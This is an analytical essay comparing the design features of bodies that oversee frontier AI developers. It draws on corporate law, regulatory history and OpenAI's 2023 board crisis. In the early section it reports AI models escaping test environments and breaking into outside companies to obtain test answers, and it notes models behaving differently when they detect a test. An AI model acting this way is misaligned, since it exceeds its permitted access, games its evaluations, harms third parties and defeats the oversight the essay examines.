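# Which design features of oversight bodies for frontier AI developers matter most

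## What bodies oversee frontier AI developers, and how can they be compared?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They make most of the decisions that affect risk themselves, such as whether to start a training run, how long to test a model, whether to release it, and whether their own staff may use it before the public does. An oversight body is any group, inside or outside a developer, whose task is to check such decisions. Several of these bodies are only weeks old, and their powers range from legal control of the company to little more than writing to it.

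### Why a developer's word is not enough

A developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that developers' internal systems can be more capable than those they release, and that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor their models.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had detected at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows of these break-ins only because the companies chose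 to report them. That seems right for Anthropic but is a bit too strong for OpenAI, since Freedman and Hadfield themselves say that Hugging Face's security team had also noticed suspicious activity.

Unequal information matters more because a developer's interests differ from everyone else's. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, and much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of fake intimate images, which harm their victims but not the developer. Liability law could in principle make developers pay for such harm, but whether it will is uncertain, because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users. These problems can arise even when managers act in good faith, because the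 benefits of a launch can seem immediate and the harm only a remote possibility.

The information gap also exists inside the company. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), point out that many company directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. Putting an oversight body at the top of the company therefore does not by itself close the gap.

### Five kinds of body

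- A governing board consists of the directors who legally control a company and can dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's directors voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, as Caputo recounts in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors, is a way of filling a governing board and not a sixth kind of body.)
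- An advisory panel can examine and recommend but cannot bind the company. Microsoft's AETHER Committee is one, at least as Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023.
- A coordinating body is an organisation or agreement through which developers set common standards for themselves. One is the White House Accord, whose six signatories have promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan another, on the model of the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, as Stan wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).
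- An outside assessor is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or checks its safeguards; it is "embedded" if it works inside the company. Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to place a team of six in OpenAI for four months, a deal whose terms appear in a commentary by thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- A regulator is a public authority with legal power over developers. The EU AI Office is one, though it shares enforcement with the wider European Commission and the member states, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues explain in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

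Oversight bodies do not always fit a single category. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what the company leaves up or takes down on its social networks, makes binding decisions on individual posts but only advises Meta on policy.

### The features to compare

Two bodies of the same kind can differ a great deal, so they have to be compared by their features, eight of which seem worth tracking. Purpose is what the body exists to protect. Appointment, removal and funding determine whether it has structural independence, meaning that the overseen company cannot choose, remove or pay the overseer at will. Without that independence, the overseer may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this concern about auditors, arguing that letting developers pick their own creates a conflict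 of interest. Caputo raises it about developers' in-house teams for the public good, and expects them to be largely ineffective unless they are independent.

Expertise and access to information are useful only together. Apollo has the expertise, but if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Stop authority is the power to prevent or halt a training run, a release or an internal use of a model. Publication covers what the body must or may make public. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The last feature is what happens if the developer ignores the body. This can range from nothing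 to an escalation ladder, a known series of responses that runs from a question through an order to the most severe sanction.

On paper, the usual arrangements look like this:

| Kind of body and its purpose | Who appoints and removes | Who pays | Expertise and access | Stop authority | What it publishes | If the developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing board: direct the company | Shareholders, or others with votes for directors | The company | Often more business than technical; sees what management reports and can demand more | Yes, over anything the company does | Little beyond what the law demands | It can dismiss the chief executive |
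| Advisory panel: examine and recommend | Usually the company | Usually the company | Subject experts; sees what the company shares | None | Varies with its charter | Members can object in public or resign |
| Coordinating body: set common standards | Member companies | Member companies | Members' own specialists; sees what members report | None, unless members grant it | The standards | Pressure from other members, perhaps expulsion |
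| Outside assessor: test models, check safeguards | The developer usually picks the assessor, which picks its own staff | Often the developer | Technical specialists; sees what its contract allows | None | Findings, within the contract's limits | It can report the disagreement or walk away |
| Regulator: enforce public rules | Government, under statute | Taxpayers or a levy on industry | Lawyers and some technical staff; can demand what statute allows | Where statute grants it | Rules and many of its decisions | Orders, fines, court action |

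Few oversight bodies have both the power to stop a model and detailed technical knowledge of it. Governing boards have that power but depend on management for technical knowledge, while assessors may know a model well but cannot stop it.

### Explaining a decision and facing consequences for it

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

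Suppose a developer releases a model before finishing the tests required by its safety framework, which is its published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The developer publishes its reasons, and an overseer questions them and concludes that they are poor. A fine or a forced withdrawal might follow, but a body can be good at obtaining and judging a developer's reasons without having the power to impose any consequence. More detailed rules are not necessarily more enforceable either. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than binding legislation and still carry no penalty.

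Requiring a company to explain its decisions has some value even when the overseer cannot punish it. Schuett and colleagues list the pressures that can follow when a company disregards a panel: public outcry, resignations from the panel, employees threatening to leave, and activist shareholders. These all depend on third parties hearing about the dispute and caring about it, so they are unreliable, especially when the disputed decision is technical or secret. The power to punish also depends on explanations, because an overseer that cannot obtain them will often not know what to punish.

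### The design choices in the literature

Schuett and colleagues give the fullest list of options for designing an "ethics board", a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and sort them into five choices. Most such boards are advisory panels, though some of the options would give them binding power.

The first choice is the board's responsibilities. The board could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management in general, interpret its ethical principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. Giving the board more tasks does not necessarily improve safety, because other teams may do their own risk assessments less thoroughly if they rely on the board's.

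A board's legal structure affects how independent it is and how quickly it gets information. An external board is a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company. It is less exposed to the company's internal incentives and can enforce the contract, but it takes longer to learn what is happening inside the company. Employees on an internal board learn things sooner, but senior management can disband the board.

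Membership covers how people join and leave, how many members a board has, what they know, how much time they give and what they earn. The authors think that a board is more independent if it picks its own later members, and that nobody should be able to remove members because of what they decided. Pay varies widely. Axon, a maker of police equipment, gave its panel members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, while members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries.

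The paper warns against treating a board's decision-making rules as formalities. A quorum that is too high makes a board less likely to act, and a board that only the company can convene will be useless in an emergency. If a "binding" decision rests on a contract, a company that defies it faces contractual liability, but the board cannot force it to comply.

The fifth choice is resources, which means money, information and outside expertise. Direct funding from the company gives it leverage, so the authors prefer less direct funding, such as the trust into which Meta paid several years' money in advance.

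The paper fairly describes itself as a toolbox, since it does not use evidence to weigh the choices against one another. A company willing to make only one concession could not learn from it whether to fund its board years ahead or give up the right to dismiss its members. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) is more prescriptive. Its minimum requirements include irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms with removal only for cause, published reasons, and a public response from the company to every decision and recommendation. However, Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the board they hold up as a model, and they treat every item on their list as essential without ranking them.

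### When a feature matters

A feature matters if the developer would have acted differently without it. Yoshino and Lemos report that, by the Oversight Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of the Board's 300-plus recommendations in whole or in part. This may reflect a great deal of influence, but the figure would be the same if Meta had mostly accepted advice to do what it already intended. It is also possible to underestimate a veto that nobody has ever used, since it may have kept some proposals from being made.

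The best evidence is therefore a case in which a developer had begun or announced a plan, an overseer intervened, and the developer changed course even though it had to give something up. A company's statement that it consulted a panel is much weaker evidence. A charter shows what a body may do, but it is weaker still as evidence of conduct.

Oversight bodies are hard to compare because there are few good cases. Only a handful of frontier developers exist, and they differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute a difference in behaviour to any single feature. The bodies are also new. OpenAI, for example, signed its agreements with four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few external assessments of whether developers keep to their safety frameworks, and attributed this to the newness of the frameworks, the scarcity of public information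 and the lack of standardised external audits. Most of the relevant decisions are also private. Outsiders don't see when a director quietly talks management out of a release, or when management overrules a warning. What does become public is probably skewed towards open disputes.

Older industries can fill part of this gap. Freedman and Hadfield point to aircraft makers, drug companies and listed companies, none of which makes the final judgment on its own safety or accounts. Decades of cases from such industries, with and without a given feature, can show whether a mechanism works at all (for example, whether auditors go easier on clients who pay them), but not how large the effect would be at an AI developer. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, while AI safety frameworks typically do not, so an overseer has less to hold a company to. AI models also improve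 noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. When evidence from an AI case conflicts with evidence from an older industry, the AI case should usually count for more, though a single case is still weak support for a general rule.

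## What difference does a stated purpose make?

An oversight body's stated purpose can help overseers decide what to attend to. Directors whose charter mentions people outside the company have a reason to ask how criminals might misuse a model, not only how well it will sell. A stated purpose can also give overseers legal cover for decisions that cost shareholders money. Finally, outsiders can judge the company by it, as critics have done with Google, which featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus when it went public in 2004. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that motto had no legal force.

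### One purpose, two opposite decisions

The purpose stated in Anthropic's charter has some legal force. The software developer Willison (2026) compared versions of the charter that a researcher had obtained from the State of Delaware. In 2021 the company committed to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and the wording in later versions is "for the long term benefit of humanity". The newer wording perhaps makes a delay easier to justify, but neither version gives much guidance about any particular model.

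Suppose a developer with this purpose has trained a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Some directors want to release it immediately, because defenders could use it to repair their systems and a less careful rival will soon sell something similar anyway. Others want to hold it back because attackers could use it too. Both groups can sincerely appeal to the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic made a similar choice in spring 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model and then released it selectively. Gadinis (2026) praises that decision for its clear reasoning. The decision fits Anthropic's purpose well, but an immediate release arguably would have too, so the purpose alone can't explain the company's choice.

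A narrower purpose could have settled whether to release the model in the example. It could have required the directors to prevent the release of any model that substantially helps attackers break into critical systems until an outside assessor confirmed that the safeguards worked. The model would then have stayed unreleased until the assessor was satisfied, however much defenders might have gained from it.

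But with a purpose this precise, the directors would have to ignore benefits that might outweigh the risk, and they would get no guidance on dangers that the drafters had not foreseen, such as models that break out of their test environment. Developers tend to combine a broad purpose in the charter with narrower rules in a safety framework. That seems sensible, but it puts most of the useful content in a document that the company writes for itself.

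### What Delaware law requires of directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The statute sets no weights or order of priority. Directors satisfy their duties if they inform themselves, have no conflicting interest in the decision, and avoid anything that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict when they balance these interests. Almost any considered decision about releasing a model would pass this test.

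Only shareholders may sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Reuters, in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, at which $2 million would buy just over a millionth of the company. A well-funded campaign group could therefore buy enough shares to meet the threshold if the company were listed. It would still have to meet the other conditions for suing on a company's behalf and show that the directors' decision fell outside the very wide range that the law protects. Even if the group won, the directors would probably not have to pay damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the directors had no conflict of interest, and Delaware companies can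 exempt directors from damages for lesser failings.

The public named in the purpose cannot sue on this ground. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by a model may still have an ordinary liability claim, but cannot sue because the board gave humanity too little weight. This rule is fairly well justified, because everybody has an interest in the long-term benefit of humanity and could otherwise challenge any release or delay.

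Non-shareholders also have no right to information about how the company pursues its purpose. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. The board picks the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then assesses its own success. Delaware doesn't require a company to publish these reports or obtain certification from a third party, though a company can bind itself to do either in its charter or bylaws.

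### How much latitude this leaves

In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery gave its first written decision on how these duties apply to a change of control, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that was short of cash, had accepted a deal that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders objected that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better price. Directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders when control changes hands, but the court held that this duty does not apply to public benefit corporations (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). It dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs conceded that the directors who approved the deal were disinterested, and did not challenge how those directors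 had balanced the other interests.

The ruling protects directors who put safety ahead of money, but its reasoning is not limited to them. It protected MPower's directors, who were trying to keep the company financed. Directors of an AI developer who chose a fast release after considering all three interests could presumably rely on it too.

The legal cover also adds less than it might seem to, at least for decisions about releases. Directors of ordinary companies must seek to maximise value over the long term, so they can already defend a delay by arguing that a disaster would drive customers away. Anthropic could make this argument especially easily, since its biggest clients include banks, insurers and drugmakers and, in Gadinis's account, it sells them trust and predictability. A public purpose matters more when the cautious choice would cost shareholders money even in the long run, or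 when somebody offers to buy the company. Gadinis gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Directors who thought Musk unfit to own Twitter would still have had to accept a high enough offer, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed their doubts against the price.

Legal scholars mostly see the latitude as a weakness in enforcement. Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, thinks Anthropic's governance can protect the company's promises from market pressure, but that the company can't fulfil them without better monitoring. He notes the company's own warnings that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it does not monitor all its deployments. A board can balance the interests honestly and still rely on bad information. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will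 come when public benefit becomes costly.

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic accepts that its legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to the public, which is why it added a trust that elects directors.

The exact wording of a purpose may matter less than the powers to enforce it. OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured in 2025, and critics took this as a bad sign. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School says the deletion did not matter much, because state attorneys general still require OpenAI's parent foundation to focus on safety and the foundation keeps a veto on safety matters. This seems right as long as those obligations last, though Fried suspects that OpenAI may ask to renegotiate them.

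### Should an overseer also promote the industry?

Many people think that a regulator should not also be responsible for helping its industry grow. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) gives a theoretical reason to agree. Some goals compete, so working on one makes the other harder to achieve. Politicians can reward an agency only for results they can observe, so an agency with two competing goals will tend to do too much for the one that is easy to measure and too little for the other.

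Biber's theory predicts that an AI agency that must both attract investment and prevent accidents will drift towards promoting investment, even if its staff care about safety and no company has captured it. Its minister can count the investment but not the accidents that the agency prevented, and a demanding safety test may put investors off. Since the theory began as an account of private firms, it also bears on the directors of public benefit corporations, who see profits every quarter but have no agreed way to measure the long-term benefit of humanity.

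Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which had to protect land as well as sell timber. There is evidence that as timber became more valuable, the service increasingly reclassified areas it had once closed to loggers. Congress responded in 1964 by reserving for itself the power to create or abolish wilderness areas.

In 1974 Congress dealt with a similar conflict by splitting an agency. The Atomic Energy Commission had both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics argued that this made it a poor safety regulator. Congress moved safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and put research and development into what became the Department of Energy. The results were mixed at best. The new regulator had a different purpose but kept many of the old agency's people and habits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission found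 that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator.

The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling, but it also promoted offshore development and collected the government's revenue from it. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). By October 2011 separate offices handled revenue, development and safety.

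It is less clear that the conflict caused the failure. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reports that the agency accepted a BP spill plan that included no method for stopping a deepwater blowout and listed walruses as Gulf wildlife. That looks like carelessness, which a regulator with a single purpose could also show. The article also reports that the agency suppressed warnings from its own scientists, which fits the theory of conflicting goals much better.

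Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, disputes that combined mandates explain such disasters. He does find that regulators with other jobs perform worse, using data on a broad set of federal agencies that includes the White House budget office's performance ratings. But he argues that dividing the jobs can sometimes be even worse, based on a formal model and a detailed study of the Minerals Management Service.

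One of his reasons is that conflicting goals may depend on tasks that need close coordination. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, some members of Congress wanted to take bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, stressed the knowledge the Fed had built up, and defenders of the existing structure added that supervising banks gave it data for setting monetary policy. Congress left supervision with the Fed and moved consumer protection to a new bureau with that single mission. Carrigan's other main reason is that an agency's priorities depend on what politicians and the public want. If they want more drilling, they can press a separate safety regulator to allow it too.

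Biber and Carrigan disagree less than this suggests. Biber also expects splitting to have a limited role, since one agency for logging and another for grazing could hardly manage the same land without a third to settle their disputes. They differ on the source of the pressure. Biber attributes much of the Forest Service's bias to the training and culture of its staff, while acknowledging that Congress also asked for more timber. Carrigan gives politics a larger part. If culture is the main cause, a new agency with new staff and one clear mission should behave differently, but if politics is the main cause, it should behave much like the old one until the politics change. The experience after 1974 fits a cultural explanation, but it also suggests that a new mandate changes culture only slowly.

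A ban on promoting the industry therefore makes more sense for individual oversight staff than for the whole oversight body. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, finds problems when employees must both support and restrain the same targets. So it would be unwise to judge the people who test a company's model by how fast that company grows.

An alternative to splitting an agency is to give a second agency a say in its decisions. Biber distinguishes second agencies that can only comment from those that can block a decision. The US Fish and Wildlife Service comes close to having blocking power when it reviews whether other agencies' projects would drive a species to extinction, because citizens can go to court to enforce the result. Biber expects blocking powers to work better than comments, but also to lead to more litigation.

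### The renamed AI safety institutes

Two public bodies that test frontier models changed their stated purpose in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its purpose. The institute would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept the task of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with developers, and gained the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. This addition made its purpose more like the combined mandates that Biber warns about.

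The work seems to have changed less than the names. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said at the time that the institute's work would stay the same, and it had already concentrated on cyber, chemical and biological risks. Later in 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment (how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend), which fits "safety" at least as well as "security". In late 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In September 2025, under their new names, they were still finding weaknesses in both companies' safeguards, according to the companies.

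The clearest change in the American work is more attention to Chinese models, starting with a published evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues, who cite the centre among their sources, report that by mid-2026 independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Such comparisons can be accurate and useful for national security, but they are also good advertising for American developers and so serve the promotional half of the mandate.

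The new name probably did not cause this shift. Prabhakar and colleagues date the change in federal policy to January 2025, when the new administration revoked the previous president's order on AI safety and asked for a plan to remove barriers to AI development. The renaming came five months later, and the same officials would probably have wanted evaluations of Chinese models whatever the centre's name. If the new purpose makes the centre more lenient towards American developers, it will most likely choose not to run some tests or publish some findings, and outsiders will have little chance of noticing.

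## Can a governing board stop the company it governs?

A governing board has the legal power to stop any model, but a company also depends on people its directors cannot command. Investors can withhold money, suppliers can withhold computing power, and employees can resign. The clearest test of how much this dependence matters came at OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday night.

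### A board with a duty to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. OpenAI told investors in writing that they might never see a return.

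No shareholder could vote out an OpenAI director, and the directors chose their own colleagues and successors. On paper this made the board more independent than most company boards, but by autumn 2023 half of its six members worked for the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president, who also chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Three other outsiders had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so the remaining three needed an executive's vote to dismiss anyone.

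Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, although it had committed about $13 billion to the company and supplied the computing power to train its models.

### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever gave the outside directors their fourth vote to dismiss Altman. Before the dismissal, he had compiled seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run the company, and sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* takes this from an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

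Around noon on Friday, San Francisco time, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. They announced shortly afterwards that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft found out minutes before the public. The directors removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers.

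On Saturday, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Altman had set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, and he says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

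On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had come to support his return, and late that evening the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened in a public letter to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff had signed by the end of the day. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

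The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If the company fell apart, they were unlikely to get that price and might not be able to sell at all. No one can say how many signed out of loyalty, how many for the money, and how many because nearly everyone else had.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. But Altman did not get everything he wanted. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the two new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Neither Altman nor Brockman immediately rejoined the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. He rejoined the board in March 2024,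 after the investigation ended.

### Did the board lack power or use it badly?

One explanation is that no board in this position could have won. The directors could fire Altman, but Microsoft could hire him and his staff to do the same work and provide the money and computers they needed. Nadella pointed out in interviews that Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology. If the employees had moved, the directors would have controlled a nonprofit with almost nobody left to carry out its mission.

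During the crisis, Toner said that the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission, and the employees held this against the board in their letter. She later told the Wall Street Journal that she was responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. Toner had a good legal case, since she owed her duty to humanity and not to the survival of a business. But a board gains little by being willing to let the company collapse if the staff can continue with the same technology at Microsoft.

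In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

The other explanation is that the directors had enough power but prepared badly. They gave the public minimal details, according to the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, so Altman's supporters could supply their own explanation. They also had no successor ready who would resist Altman's return, and went through two interim chief executives in three days.

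The findings of WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, fit this explanation better. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not oblige it to remove him. The directors had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. They did not expect to destabilise the company. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

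These findings deserve some caution because OpenAI did not release the full report, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. But Toner agrees with the central point, and told the Wall Street Journal that the decision was about trust and not AI safety.

### How much the directors knew

Toner's main complaint is that the board could not get reliable information. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she recalls that the directors did not receive what they needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing, and that this was impossible without trust in the chief executive. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports that she accused Altman of "outright lying to the board" on the TED AI Show. She added that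 he had lied to other directors to try to push her out.

Her best-known example is that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. This is a bit less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, developers had already had access to the same family of models for months, and few people inside the company expected it to become popular. Still, the directors heard about the launch too late to object, and an oversight body can't use its authority to stop a release unless it learns of the release beforehand.

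The board's lack of information also helps explain why it was poorly prepared. Toner said on the TED show that the directors kept their plan secret because they thought Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. They could not sound out Microsoft, consult many employees or interview candidates for his job without a serious risk that he would hear of it. A board with its own staff and lawyers, and regular access to employees below the chief executive, might have been able to prepare more thoroughly in secret.

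Sutskever's change of mind is a reason to doubt that better preparation would have been enough. He had compiled much of the evidence himself, and he still changed sides within three days when the company seemed about to collapse. Most employees, however, had seen no evidence at all. A detailed public account and a successor they respected might have kept enough of them at OpenAI for the company to survive. But the board would still have been asking them to risk a lot of money, and Microsoft's offer would still have been open. The lack of preparation probably explains why the staff united against the board so quickly, but the board had no way to recover because they could leave so easily.

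The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a model's release. Dismissing a popular chief executive can threaten every employee's job and shares. Delaying one release usually costs the company some revenue and gives few people a reason to resign, so a board might manage that even if it would fail to remove the chief executive.

In November 2026, Toner told The Verge's podcast Decoder that she would "of course" vote the same way again and that the directors had known the decision would be painful. Asked whether Altman is trustworthy, she replied that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future rest on any one person being trustworthy (Infobae, *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología*, 2026). She therefore favours different structures that involve more people with more points of view.

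### The restructuring of 2025

Sam Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have held a minority stake and run charitable projects in areas like health care and education.

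OpenAI had good reason to seek the consent of the Delaware and California attorneys general to its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets held in that state. After both intervened, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. The two attorneys general then negotiated conditions and agreed not to object, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

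The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, worth some $130 billion at the time, according to KPBS (2025). It controls the company through a special class of shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors and the right to remove them. Under a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its main assets, or to create other shares that carry the right to vote for directors.

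The most unusual condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests, but here they may not consider those interests. Someone still has to decide which issues the rule covers. A launch date, for example, affects both revenue and the time available for testing, so a director who wanted to treat it as a commercial matter could probably find an argument for that. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, welcomes the rule in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) but regrets that it does not explicitly cover lobbying and other decisions in which profit may conflict with the mission.

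The Foundation's control also has limits. Shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to shares, the other shareholders would at first have needed about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation's 26 percent to remove a director. They will need a smaller fraction as new investors dilute the Foundation's stake. The Foundation's board may also decide to give up the Foundation's special shares, which would end many of its rights. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control.

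The new structure also gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour speed. If the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, the Foundation can get more shares. Its original stake implied a company value of about $500 billion, so the threshold is roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions about releasing models.

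### The power to halt a release

The Foundation exercises its power over individual models through its Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee began in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first members. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer. In September 2024 the board made him chair, Altman left, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release.

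OpenAI's restructuring turned its safety committee's authority over releases into a commitment to public officials. The committee can require safeguards and even halt the release of a model that is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI also promised California a contract between the company and the OpenAI Foundation that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

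It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or the internal use of a model. Both attorneys general mention only releases when describing the committee's power to halt. The approval right could be broader, but its scope depends on the contract and on a September 2024 board resolution, which Not For Private Gain describes as non-public. This matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during testing, when there was no release to veto.

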